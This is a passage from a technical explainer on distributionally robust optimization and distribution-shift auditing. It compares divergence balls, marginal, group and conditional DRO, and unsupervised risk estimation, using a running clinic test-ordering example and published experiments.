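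Training minimises the right-hand side over the model and $\eta$ together. Patients with losses below $\eta$ contribute nothing, so reducing their losses further doesn't lower the objective. With $\alpha=0.2$ and 1,000 patients, each training step is aimed at reducing the 200 largest losses, and the patients with those losses can change as the model changes.

At the clinic, $\alpha=0.2$ means that no kind of patient may become more than five times as common. The routine-testing clinic meets this limit, since its largest increase is 4.5 times. The rule that follows the test order makes 160 errors in 1,000, and all of them fit into the worst fifth, together with 40 patients whom it classifies correctly. Its worst-case error is therefore

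$$\frac{0.16}{0.2}=80\%.$$

The other three deterministic rules are wrong about at least 400 patients, enough to fill the worst fifth, so their worst-case error is 100%. When $\alpha$ is 0.16 or below, all four rules have a worst-case error of 100%, so DRO can't be used to choose between them.

The group behind the 80% figure contains all 120 healthy patients who got a test and all 40 sick patients who didn't, so at least three-fifths of it are healthy people whom doctors tested. A hospital would see such a group only if its doctors chose whom to test very badly. The ball still includes this group because the ball limits only how much the proportions change.

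### What larger sets cost in data

Duchi and Namkoong also work out the statistical price of a larger set. They study divergences for which $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$ when $t$ is large. For a given radius $\rho$, the set grows as $k$ falls towards 1, because it becomes cheaper to give a few records a very large weight. The worst-case risk again has a dual that involves only the tail of the losses:

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{c_k(\rho)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^{\,k_*}]\big)^{1/k_*}+\eta\Big\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

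with $c_k(\rho)=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$. For $k=2$ the formula squares the excess losses, and for $k=1.5$ it cubes them. Averages of high powers are hard to estimate, because they can depend on events so rare that the sample barely contains them.

For bounded losses and a fixed model class of limited complexity, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the trained model's worst-case risk approaches the lowest achievable one at a rate of

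$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}$$

in the number of examples $n$, up to a logarithmic factor. With $k=2$, this is the usual $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the gap takes four times as many patients. With $k=1.5$ it takes eight times as many, and with $k=1.25$ it takes 32 times as many. They also prove lower bounds that match these rates up to logarithmic factors, so no cleverer algorithm avoids the cost in general. The lower bounds concern the least favourable distributions. Under smoothness conditions, the ordinary rate returns once the sample is large enough.

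### Choosing the radius

The radius determines what the guarantee covers, and the theory offers several ways to choose it. The most common in the Wasserstein literature starts from sampling error. A *concentration bound* states how far a sample is likely to lie from the distribution it came from. For records with $m$ numerical variables and no very heavy tails, it gives a radius proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{\ln(c/\beta)}{N}\Big)^{1/\max(m,2)}$$

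for large samples, where $N$ is the number of records, $\beta$ is the permitted chance of missing the true distribution, and $c$ is a constant. With ten variables, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many records. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Data-Driven Decision Making*, calls this choice safe but potentially conservative, since it ignores how difficult the particular dataset is.

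A concentration bound also covers only the gap between the clinic's records and the clinic itself, not the shift a hospital is concerned about. As the records accumulate, the radius shrinks to zero, but other clinics do not become more similar to this one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that with a vanishing radius, DRO guards against overfitting. Protecting against shift requires a radius that stays fixed as the data grow, as in Duchi and Namkoong's work.

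Duchi and Namkoong consider how to choose the divergence and radius an important open question, and they propose two rules of thumb. The first is to sort the training data into five groups by the value to predict, hold back a fifth of each group, and pick the setting whose model does best on its worst held-back group. The second is to tune on a small extra dataset from a population known to be harder than average. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, they tuned the model on 100 examples from a moderately unusual group, and it did well on a much rarer group that never appeared in training. Both methods assume that differences within the available data resemble those the model will face after training.

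Guo uses models to learn both the centre and the radius of the ball. One model estimates the whole distribution, and this estimate replaces the observed data as the centre. A second model predicts how wrong the estimate is likely to be, which gives the radius. A *calibration* step then compares predicted radii with the distances that turned out to be necessary in earlier problems, and adjusts new radii by an amount that would have sufficed in about 95% of them. The new ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%, provided that the new problem is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

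Guo's experiments show that better coverage doesn't guarantee better decisions. In 25,000 simulated stocking problems, the calibrated balls contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time, against 91.1% for balls centred on the data with a radius chosen by resampling. Yet decisions based on the calibrated balls exceeded the cost of the best possible decision by 1.22 on average, against 0.68 for the resampled ones. In a separate test with shifts, the calibrated method's coverage was 94.7% on conditions between those it had learned from, 76.2% in an unfamiliar high range, and 19.4% when the predictive model had the wrong form. These three figures depend on an approximate distance. In a simulated sequence with an abrupt change, a radius that adapted as new observations arrived achieved 94.9% coverage, against 59.3% for one that did not adapt, but adapting requires feedback after deployment.

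### Bounds for the new distribution

Earlier theory mostly described DRO's performance either on the training distribution or on the worst distribution in the ball. Li and colleagues bound its loss on the particular distribution that arrives. Let $d$ be the Wasserstein distance from the training distribution to the new one, and suppose that moving a record by one unit changes its loss by at most $L$. The model's excess loss, compared with the best model for the new distribution, is then at most

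$$L\max(d-r,0)\;+\;\Lambda_r\;+\;(J_S-J_T)\;+\;\text{sampling error}.$$

The first term is the part of the shift that lies outside a ball of radius $r$. The second, $\Lambda_r$, is how much the worst risk in the ball exceeds the average risk at its centre, for the model that is best on the training distribution. $J_S$ and $J_T$ are the lowest achievable risks on the training and new distributions, and the choice of method doesn't affect them. Ordinary training has the same kind of bound with $r=0$.

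Each unit of radius up to $d$ subtracts $L$ from the bound and adds at most $L$ through $\Lambda_r$. The bound therefore improves only if the loss rises more slowly than the limit $L$ allows. Beyond $d$, a larger radius can only increase $\Lambda_r$. The result assumes bounded data and a bounded loss without jumps, so with continuous inputs it doesn't apply directly to error rates.

A small example from the same work shows that DRO sometimes adds no protection beyond ordinary training. The model chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, its loss is $|1-xz|$, and every training record has $z=1$. Ordinary training picks $x=1$, and so does DRO for every radius below 1.

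Li and colleagues compare DRO with *robust satisficing*, a method that doesn't need a radius. The designer chooses an acceptable loss $\tau$, and the method minimises the rate at which the loss can exceed $\tau$ as the distribution moves away from the data. If the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, DRO has the better bound, apart from sampling error. DRO's defenders recommend it for this situation. If the designer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can have the better bound.

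### Noise and misclassified cases

The main objection is that the adversary in a divergence ball has too much freedom. It puts weight on whichever records have the highest losses, and these may be mistakes in the data. Suppose a model diagnoses every patient correctly, but the hospital has recorded 5% of the diagnoses wrongly. Those records have the largest losses, so they make up a quarter of the worst fifth. With $\alpha=0.05$, the model would train only on the wrongly recorded diagnoses.

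For classification the difficulty goes deeper. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that with the 0-or-1 loss, DRO over a divergence ball ranks models in the same order as their ordinary error. The reason is that a record's loss shows only whether the model got it wrong. The adversary's best strategy is to increase the weight of all errors equally. If $e$ is the ordinary error rate, the worst-case error is the largest $q$ for which

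$$e\,f\!\Big(\frac{q}{e}\Big)+(1-e)\,f\!\Big(\frac{1-q}{1-e}\Big)\le\rho .$$

This expression depends on the model only through $e$, and $q$ rises with $e$ until it reaches 1. The same is true in the clinic example. With $\alpha=0.2$, a rule's worst-case error is five times its ordinary error, capped at 100%, so the rule with the lowest ordinary error wins. The two-clinic ambiguity set led to "always healthy" because it allowed only doctors' habits to change. The worst-fifth ball also allows many other changes, and it leads to the rule that ordinary training would have chosen.

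The theorem holds for any class of models whose lowest worst-case error is below 100%. It doesn't cover models that predict at random, whose expected loss on a record can lie between 0 and 1. The coin toss, for example, has an error of 50%, which is lower than 80%. *Obtaining Explainable Classification Models using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) describes a related problem with classifiers made of simple rules, where DRO can behave undesirably because the misclassification loss takes only two values.

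In practice, training uses a smooth substitute for the 0-or-1 loss, and Hu and colleagues have two results for that case. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, DRO with common substitute losses again gives the classifier that is optimal for the training distribution, at least on the cases the adversary gives weight to. With limited data and a restricted model that has a single numerical output, a solution of DRO is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to large errors. The steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers but does not necessarily make its error rate more robust.

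Hu and colleagues tested linear models on eight standard datasets. Divergence DRO had a higher ordinary error than ordinary training on all eight, though by only 0.1 points on one. When they measured the worst error over changes in how common each class was, DRO did better than ordinary training on two datasets, the same on one and worse on five. They suspect outliers are the cause.

### The defenders' reply

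Duchi and Namkoong's work provides most of a reply. They aim for low loss on hard cases, and in many problems the loss measures more than the number of errors. In regression, where a model predicts a number, training and evaluation can use the same loss. Hu and colleagues agree that DRO may then provide real robustness, if the data contain no outliers. When Duchi and Namkoong predicted violent crime rates for US communities, DRO greatly reduced the largest errors, while the median error stayed similar or rose slightly.

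A restricted model also has to compromise between groups, and DRO can change the compromise. Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers on handwritten digits with up to 10% replaced by typed ones, without labels showing which were typed. With 10% typed digits in training, DRO cut the error on typed digits from 2.1% to 0.61%. The error on handwritten digits rose by at most about 0.2 percentage points. This doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues' theorem about error rates, because the theorem concerns the worst distribution in the ball and the typed digits need not be the worst group.

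The gain depended on having some typed digits to reweight. With none in the training data, the error fell only from 17.35% to 16.78%, and on the digit 6 it rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. One would expect this of a divergence set, which can't add new kinds of records.

Results on photographs of 120 dog breeds are harder to interpret. DRO raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17%, where a prediction counts as correct if the right breed is among the model's top five. But overall accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, although the theory predicts that it should fall. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that DRO helped partly by reducing overfitting. None of these experiments used a shift recorded between two real deployments.

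DRO hasn't necessarily failed when it returns the ordinary model. Duchi and Namkoong show that if a linear model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the same coefficients minimise the loss at every level of severity. DRO then returns those coefficients for every divergence ball, because no others would do better on the hard cases.

The reply is weaker on noise, because a mislabelled patient and a patient with a rare form of the disease both have high losses, and nothing in the ball distinguishes them. Hu and colleagues address this by restricting the adversary. The user sorts the training data into groups, for example by diagnosis or collection site, and the adversary may change only the proportions of the groups. It can no longer pick out individual errors, so the theorem no longer applies.

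On a census dataset, this version raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7% but cut the worst error over changes in class proportions from 30.4% to 19.1%. Unrestricted divergence DRO left that worst error at 30.4%. The user has to define the groups from knowledge of how the distribution might change, which the ball was supposed to make unnecessary.

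## Letting one named component shift and holding the rest fixed

Researchers who prefer to name a component object that many of the distributions in a ball could never occur. The clinic's worst fifth, with its error of 80%, is an example. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model chosen for an implausible worst case does worse on the distributions it is actually used on. Real differences between hospitals can be much more systematic. In the paper's example, diabetic patients at a small rural hospital differ in age from those at a large city hospital, but patients of a given age respond to a drug in the same way at both.

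When only one component may change, the clinic's worst cases are easy to work out. Take the rule that follows the test order. It is wrong about 25% of the tested patients and 8% of the untested ones. If only the mix of tested and untested patients changes, the worst fifth can consist entirely of tested patients, and the error is 25%. If only prevalence changes, the worst clinic is one with no sick patients at all, because the rule is wrong about 20% of the healthy and 10% of the sick. The error there is 20%. If doctors change their habits by 10 percentage points in the wrong direction for each group, they test 80% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, which gives

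$$0.4\times 0.2+0.6\times 0.3=26\%.$$

With no limit on how doctors order tests, the error is 100%. The table adds the other three rules.

| What may change | Follow the test order | Always "healthy" | Always "sick" | Reverse the test order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Mix of tested and untested patients, up to the worst fifth | 25% | 75% | 92% | 92% |
| Prevalence, without limit | 20% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
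| Each testing rate, by up to 10 points | 26% | 40% | 60% | 94% |
| Testing rates, without limit | 100% | 40% | 60% | 100% |

A designer using the min-max formula would reject the rule that follows the test order only in the last row. Some causal methods assume the situation in that row, because they protect against changes of any size in the named component, usually by ignoring whatever depends on it. This lowers accuracy at the original clinic by 24 points. Singh and colleagues object to unlimited shifts for this reason, and they also object to balls around the joint distribution. They let the designer mark which variables can change and then limit how far their distribution can move.

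In the clinic example, the choice of rule depends on the limit set on the shift. If both testing rates move $t$ points in the wrong direction, the rule's error is $16+t$ per cent, so it beats "always healthy" until $t$ reaches 24. A hospital can therefore choose between the two rules by judging whether both rates could get worse by more than 24 points, without an exact forecast of doctors' habits.

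### Changing only the mix of inputs

*Marginal DRO*, which Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, fixes the whole relation between input and label. Only the distribution of the inputs $X$ may change, to that of any subpopulation making up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training population. The worst-case risk has nearly the same dual as the worst-fifth ball of the previous section:

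$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\eta\big)_+\Big]+\eta\Big\}.$$

The joint version selects the tail of the individual losses $\ell$, whereas this one has an inner expectation that first averages the loss over all the labels that can occur with the same input. At the clinic, each patient's loss is 0 or 1, and the joint adversary selects the patients with a loss of 1. The marginal adversary can use only the average losses, 25% for tested patients and 8% for untested ones. It can't separate the healthy tested patients from the sick ones, so the error falls from 80% to 25%.

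Averaging first also deals with much of the label noise that troubled the joint ball. Take the earlier model that diagnoses everyone correctly, at a hospital that recorded 5% of the diagnoses wrongly. If the mistakes are unrelated to anything in the records, the expected loss is 5% for every kind of patient, so the marginal worst case is 5%, against 25% for the joint version. (Mistakes concentrated in one kind of patient would still count against the model.)

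Duchi and colleagues illustrate this with a line through the origin. The model predicts $\theta X$, and the loss is the absolute error. For 85% of the data, $X$ lies between 0 and 1, and $Y$ equals $X$ plus a lot of noise. For the other 15%, $X$ lies between −1 and 0, and $Y$ is exactly $-X$. Ordinary training gives $\theta=1$, which fits the majority but leaves the minority with an average loss of 1. Joint DRO puts more weight on large losses, which are mostly in the majority because of the noise. Marginal DRO puts more weight on the minority and gives a slope nearer to zero.

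A straight line has to trade one group off against the other, but with unlimited data, a model that can give the best answer for each input separately stays optimal however the mix of inputs changes. The clinic's rule is an example, because "sick" is the better answer for tested patients and "healthy" for untested ones, whatever the proportions. So marginal DRO helps most when the model is too simple for the data, or when some kinds of input are so rare that ordinary training fits them badly.

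The designer can restrict the adversary further by letting only some of the inputs shift. If $X_1$ is the country where a photograph was taken, the designer can apply the same formula to $X_1$ alone and treat everything else, including the image itself, as part of the "label". This requires a stronger assumption, because the joint distribution of images and labels within each country must stay the same.

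### Estimating an average that nobody observes

The expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]$ is hard to obtain because a hospital sees each patient once. If several people label the same input, as they often do for text and images, their losses can be averaged. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes smoothly, so that similar inputs have similar expected losses. Their method may move loss from one training example to another, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and it counts only the loss that remains above $\eta$ afterwards. A large loss surrounded by small ones can be spread over its neighbours with little penalty until none of it exceeds $\eta$, whereas the losses in a cluster of large ones would have to move to more distant examples, at a larger penalty.

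A smoothness constant $L$ sets the penalty for moving loss. At $L=0$ there is no penalty, so all the losses average out and the method becomes ordinary training. At infinite $L$ no loss moves, and the method becomes joint DRO. The designer must therefore also choose $L$, though in simulations marginal DRO beat joint DRO for values of $L$ spanning several orders of magnitude.

The guarantee is weak when there are many input variables. With $d$ variables and $n$ examples, the error term in the best proven bound shrinks as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, so with ten variables, halving it takes 2,048 times as many examples. Marginal DRO did much better in simulations than this bound suggests. With 50 variables, it did worse than joint DRO at 100 examples, but with more than 1,000 it beat both joint DRO and ordinary training on the worst 5% of inputs. Duchi and colleagues suspect that their bound is conservative.

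Computation is a more serious obstacle. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) point out that each training step requires solving a problem with $n^2$ variables, or 100 million for 10,000 patients, and that the approach doesn't scale to deep networks, which can overfit the training data. (Namkoong is an author of both papers.) They instead evaluate a finished model, by finding the smallest share $\alpha$ at which its worst-case loss is still acceptable. If the hospital accepts 20% errors and only the mix of tested and untested patients can change, that share is 67.5% at the clinic. Every subpopulation at least that large stays within the 20% limit, but some smaller ones exceed it.

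### How marginal DRO performed

The cleanest test used 1,989 human ratings of how similar two words are, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each pair of words had 13 raters, so Duchi and colleagues could score predictions against the average rating and exclude individual disagreement. All the methods had a low average error, but on the hardest 5% or so of word pairs, ordinary training was close to random guessing. Joint DRO accounted for much of the improvement on those pairs, cutting the error by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further.

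In another experiment, researchers trained linear models to predict quality scores from the chemistry of 1,500 red wines, then tested them on white wines. Marginal DRO had lower losses than both alternatives, on white wines overall and on their hardest subgroups. This result is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover it, since white wines are not a subpopulation of red ones and the relation between chemistry and quality may differ too.

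The third dataset records people convicted of crimes and whether they reoffended. Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers without specifying which groups to protect, split the test data by each of seven attributes in turn, and measured the error on the side of each split where the classifier did worse. They repeated this for 100 random divisions of the data.

| Method | Six of the splits | Young against not young |
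|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, error | 37.5% to 37.9% | 44.6% |
| Joint DRO, squared version, change in points | +9.0 to +10.9 | +4.0 |
| Marginal DRO, better of two settings, change in points | −1.1 to −2.6 | +0.4 |

Joint DRO clearly hurt performance here, as expected when the outcome is very noisy. The gains from marginal DRO are small, with margins of error of about 0.7 to 1.1 points, and it shows no gain on the split with the highest error. The paper's text gives the largest reduction as 3%, on the split between young and old, but its table doesn't support this. On this evidence, averaging out the noise mainly avoids the harm that joint DRO does.

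### Changing the proportions of named groups

*Group DRO* restricts the adversary to the proportions of named groups $g$, as Hu and colleagues did to stop it from picking out individual errors. No mixture can have a higher average loss than its worst ingredient, so if the proportions can take any values, the worst-case risk is

$$\max_g\ \mathbb{E}[\ell\mid g].$$

At the clinic, groups based on diagnosis give the 20% figure, and groups based on the test order give 25%.

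Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this to large networks. Their groups combined the label with a misleading feature, such as the kind of bird in a photograph with the kind of background. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which brings every group's training loss near zero, so minimising the largest group loss then changes little. The method raised accuracy on the worst group substantially only when they also used strong regularisation or stopped training early. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, later got comparable results by evening out the sizes of groups or classes. They found that group labels mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training.

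The choice of groups can make the problem impossible to solve. If the clinic groups patients by both diagnosis and test order, it has four groups, and any deterministic rule based only on the test order is wrong about everyone in at least one of them. A bird classifier can avoid this because the photograph also shows the bird.

### Changing one conditional distribution

Neither the mix of inputs nor a list of groups quite matches the worry about doctors' habits. That worry concerns $P(O\mid Y)$, and Subbaswamy and colleagues built their method for shifts in such conditional distributions. Once an auditor has sorted the variables into mutable ones $W$ and immutable ones $Z$, the method finds the worst subsample of a chosen size $\alpha$:

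$$\sup_h\ \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid W,Z]\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[h(W,Z)\mid Z]=\alpha .$$

The function $h$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the proportion of each kind of patient to include. The constraint makes the method take the same share of patients at every value of $Z$, so it can't fill the subsample with old or sick people. Among patients with the same $Z$, it selects the ones whose test orders make the model do badly. In the dual, the single threshold $\eta$ becomes a separate threshold for each value of $Z$.

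One such audit tested models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis, and the audit used 10,000 patients held back from training. Doctors ordered the relevant test for 11% of patients at that hospital and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The worst subsample reached the second hospital's ordering rate when it made up 39% of the audit data, and the model's estimated accuracy on that subsample roughly matched its real accuracy at the second hospital.

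This is one of the few checks of a worst-case estimate against a real change of hospital, and the result was favorable. But it covers only one pair of hospitals, and the auditors used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose which point on the curve to examine. High accuracy is also easy to achieve when a disease is rare. At the first hospital, a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be correct for 97.9% of patients.

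The audit also found that the model fails when the correlation between having sepsis and getting a test weakens, as it did in the smaller and worse subsamples. The model is therefore at risk in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, though doubling the ordering rate harmed it only slightly. A second model, designed to withstand changes in test ordering, held up better, and the difference was statistically significant for subsamples of 10% or less.

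The expected loss in the formula has to come from another fitted model, whose errors can bias the answer. Subbaswamy and colleagues say their estimator corrects for this. Li and colleagues, who have a competing estimator, reply that it doesn't and that the proof contains important errors. If Li and colleagues are right, the audit's confidence intervals are less trustworthy than they look, although the match with the second hospital doesn't depend on the proof.

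Even a perfect estimator could only reweight what is in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department, so we can't use emergency department records to estimate how well a model would perform in intensive care.

### Choosing a size that means something

Naming the right component doesn't guarantee a plausible worst case. Take the worst fifth of the clinic's sick patients and the worst fifth of its healthy ones. A tenth of the sick went untested, so they fill half of the sick places. A fifth of the healthy were tested, so they fill all of the healthy places. The error is

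$$0.4\times0.5+0.6\times1=80\%,$$

exactly the figure for the joint ball. The two adversaries can in fact choose the same patients. Holding prevalence fixed has bought nothing here, because a fifth is a generous allowance when the rule makes only 16% errors.

Thams and colleagues found a starker case. In their simulated hospital, half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. For any subpopulation share below 27%, including the seemingly moderate 20%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. At 20%, this is possible because more than a fifth of the healthy patients were tested and more than a fifth of the sick were not, which is enough of each to fill the subsample.

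They prefer to describe the change itself. In a *parametric robustness set*, a few numbers say how a component may move. For test ordering they write

$$P_\delta(O=1\mid Y)=\sigma\big(\eta(Y)+\delta_0+\delta_1Y\big),$$

where $\eta(Y)$ is the present log-odds of a test, $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, $\delta_0$ raises or lowers testing for everybody, and $\delta_1$ adds a further change for the sick. An auditor can look at the worst case, ask a doctor whether it makes sense, and tighten the bounds if it doesn't.

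The example takes three rounds, for a model with 75% accuracy that uses both the test order and the test result. With no bounds on the shift, the worst accuracy is 16%, at an unrealistic hospital that tests only healthy patients. With $\delta_1$ between −1 and 1, it is 50%, at a hospital that tests nobody. The third round drops $\delta_1$ and lets the overall testing rate fall by at most 20 points. The worst accuracy is then 69%, with doctors testing about 49% of sick patients and 11% of healthy ones. A hospital administrator could understand and dispute these testing rates much more easily than a subpopulation share of 20%.

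For many variables at once, searching through all the shifts is slow, and estimates made by reweighting the data can be very noisy. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic around the training distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^{\top}g+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta .$$

Both $g$ and $H$ can be estimated from the original data. When everyone's log-odds of a test shift by the same amount, $g$ is the average covariance between the loss and the test order among patients with the same condition. At the clinic, $g$ is $0.4\times(-0.09)+0.6\times0.16=0.06$, and $H$ is about 0.086. The approximation is good for small shifts but unreliable for large ones. If everyone's log-odds rise by 1, the predicted error is 26.3% and the true error is 25.8%. If they rise by 3, the predicted error is 73% but the true error is 50%.

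The researchers tested the approximation on a classifier that guesses gender from computer-generated faces, where 31 numbers controlled how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred. Within a fixed limit on the total shift, the approximation found changes that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. A search by reweighting took about 200 times as long and found changes that lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, though it estimated 82.1%. The researchers used synthetic faces so that they could generate each shifted population and measure the classifier's actual accuracy on it.

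The set of allowed shifts can be too narrow. A uniform change in log-odds preserves the ratio of a sick patient's odds of being tested to a healthy patient's, which is 36 to 1 at the clinic. The ratio is 1 to 1 at the routine-testing clinic, so the kind of set used in the third round excludes that clinic, however large the set is. Yet the sepsis audit identified this wide, unselective testing as dangerous. Thams and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false confidence if the specified shifts omit an important real one.

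### When the fixed part moves

With any of these methods, the designer may hold fixed a component that actually shifts. The marginal worst-case error at the clinic is 25%, assuming that three-quarters of tested patients are sick. At the routine-testing clinic, where doctors test nearly everyone, only 40% of tested patients are sick, and the same rule has an error rate of 58%.

We sometimes have good reason to trust that $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed. If people produce the labels by looking at $X$, as when they rate pairs of words, it should stay the same when they see a different selection of pairs. The assumption is less safe when something unrecorded affects the label and varies between populations, a problem called *unmeasured confounding*. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. Income and location also matter, and if they are missing from the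 data, reoffending rates for the same crime can differ between groups.

Even when the distribution is factored by cause and effect, changing one component can change another that was meant to stay fixed. Suppose doctors test the patients who look most ill, and nobody records how ill a patient looks. If a hospital starts testing everybody, the sick patients who get a test will include milder cases, with milder results. The auditor meant to change only the test orders, but the distribution of results for tested, sick patients changes too. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore say that a shift can represent a real policy change only if $Z$ includes enough variables to adjust for such hidden causes. Singh and colleagues assume that there are none. We can learn how often the relation between inputs and labels changes in practice only from records of past shifts.

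Duchi and colleagues' reply is to allow for a hidden variable $C$ of limited influence. They assume that knowing $C$ would never change the expected loss for a given input by more than $\delta$:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X,C]\,\big|\le\delta .$$

The adversary may then choose subpopulations by $C$ as well as by $X$. This raises the worst-case risk by at most $\delta$, so at the clinic it is at most $25\%+\delta$. To cover the routine-testing clinic, where the rule is wrong for 60% of tested patients, $\delta$ must be at least 35 points, which raises the bound to at least 60%.

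In training, $\delta$ increases the penalty for moving loss between examples. At $\delta=0$ the method is marginal DRO. As $\delta$ grows, less of the noise averages out, until the method becomes joint DRO and is just as pessimistic. The extension also gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss and doesn't guarantee that the trained model is close to the best available.

Duchi and colleagues simulated a hidden variable and got roughly the pattern they expected. The stronger the hidden variable, the larger the $\delta$ that gave the lowest worst-case loss, and both joint DRO and ordinary training did worse. They knew how strong the variable was because they had built it, but a hospital's records don't contain $C$, so someone who knows the hospital has to supply $\delta$.

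## Assuming only independence or a clean majority

The methods in the last two sections start from a distribution that the hospital has measured. A designer who doubts that any measured value will hold at a new clinic can instead assume something about the structure of the data, such as that three tests make their mistakes independently or that most of the records are genuine. This is the strict form of partial specification, in which the designer makes the fewest statistical assumptions that permit an answer and lets everything else be arbitrary.

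*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives linear regression as a simple case. Suppose that

$$y=\langle w,x\rangle+v,\qquad \mathbb{E}[v\mid x]=0 .$$

The noise $v$ can have any shape, and its spread can differ from patient to patient, as long as it averages to zero for every $x$. If we multiply both sides by $x$ and take averages, the noise term vanishes, leaving $\mathbb{E}[xy]=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\,w$. We can estimate both averages from the data and solve for $w$ if no input is redundant. The same $w$ minimises the squared error even when the mix of inputs changes. Averages of products like these are called *moments*, and econometricians have long used moment equations to estimate particular quantities without modelling the whole distribution.

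### Three views and no labels

The regression example still needs labels and a fixed relation between $x$ and $y$. Steinhardt and Liang need neither. They study *unsupervised risk estimation*, which means estimating a model's error without labels. For example, a hospital that installs a model at a new clinic may have the patients' records but no diagnoses, and want to know the model's error there. This is impossible without assumptions, because the relation between records and diagnoses could be anything.

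One approach assumes that each input splits into three *views* that are independent given the label. At a hospital, these might be a scan, a blood test and a questionnaire. Among sick patients, and separately among healthy ones, a misleading scan must not change the chance of a misleading blood test. The prevalence of the disease, the reliability of each view and the appearance of the scans can all change at once, by any amount.

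The loss must also add up across the views:

$$\ell=A(x)-\sum_{v=1}^{3} f_v(x_v,y).$$

Here $f_v(x_v,i)$ is the score that view $v$ contributes to label $i$, and $A$ doesn't depend on the label. A model with one neural network per view fits this form if it sums the networks' scores, converts the totals to probabilities, and uses the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label as its loss.

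Let $h_v$ be the list of scores from view $v$, one for each of the $k$ labels. Let $\pi_j$ be the share of patients with label $j$, and $m_{v,j}$ the average of $h_v$ among them. For patients with the same label, independence makes the average of a product of scores from different views equal to the product of the averages. Adding up over the labels gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h_1\otimes h_2\otimes h_3]=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j\; m_{1,j}\otimes m_{2,j}\otimes m_{3,j}.$$

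The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies entries from the three lists in every combination, so each side is a $k\times k\times k$ block of numbers, or *tensor*. The left-hand side involves no labels, so the hospital can estimate it from the new clinic's records. A *tensor decomposition* algorithm then splits the block into the $k$ terms on the right. This step needs the third view because two views give only a flat table, which usually splits into such terms in many different ways. Steinhardt and Liang note that two views don't determine the risk in general.

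Once the averages are known, the risk follows:

$$R=\mathbb{E}[A(x)]-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j\sum_{v=1}^{3}(m_{v,j})_j .$$

Halving the error of the estimate takes about four times as many records. The number of records needed also grows when one label is rare and, in practice, roughly as the cube of the number of labels. It doesn't depend on the size of the input. The argument doesn't use the training distribution, so the new clinic's data can differ from the old clinic's by any amount.

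### A case with two labels

Suppose there are two labels, $+1$ for "sick" and $-1$ for "healthy", and three classifiers, one per view, with accuracies 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Each classifier is equally accurate on the sick and the healthy. Let $b=2\times\text{accuracy}-1$, the average product of a classifier's output and the true label. The three values of $b$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

Because the errors are independent, the average product of two classifiers' outputs is the product of their $b$ values. When both labels are equally common, these are the pairwise correlations:

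$$c_{12}=0.48,\qquad c_{13}=0.32,\qquad c_{23}=0.24 .$$

The hospital can compute them without a single diagnosis, from the fact that the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of patients. Multiplying the two correlations that involve the first classifier and dividing by the third leaves $b_1^2$, so

$$b_1=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}}=0.8,$$

and the accuracy is $(1+0.8)/2=0.9$. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), which uses such triplets to combine noisy sources of labels, describes three conditionally independent variables as the source of minimal signal. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, proved that their own estimates for the two-label problem approach the true accuracies as the data grow, provided the errors are independent.

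With only the first two classifiers, the hospital would know only that $b_1b_2=0.48$. If both beat chance, the first classifier's accuracy could be anything from 74% to 100%, which still limits its error to at most 26%. Steinhardt and Liang left open whether two views give a bound in general.

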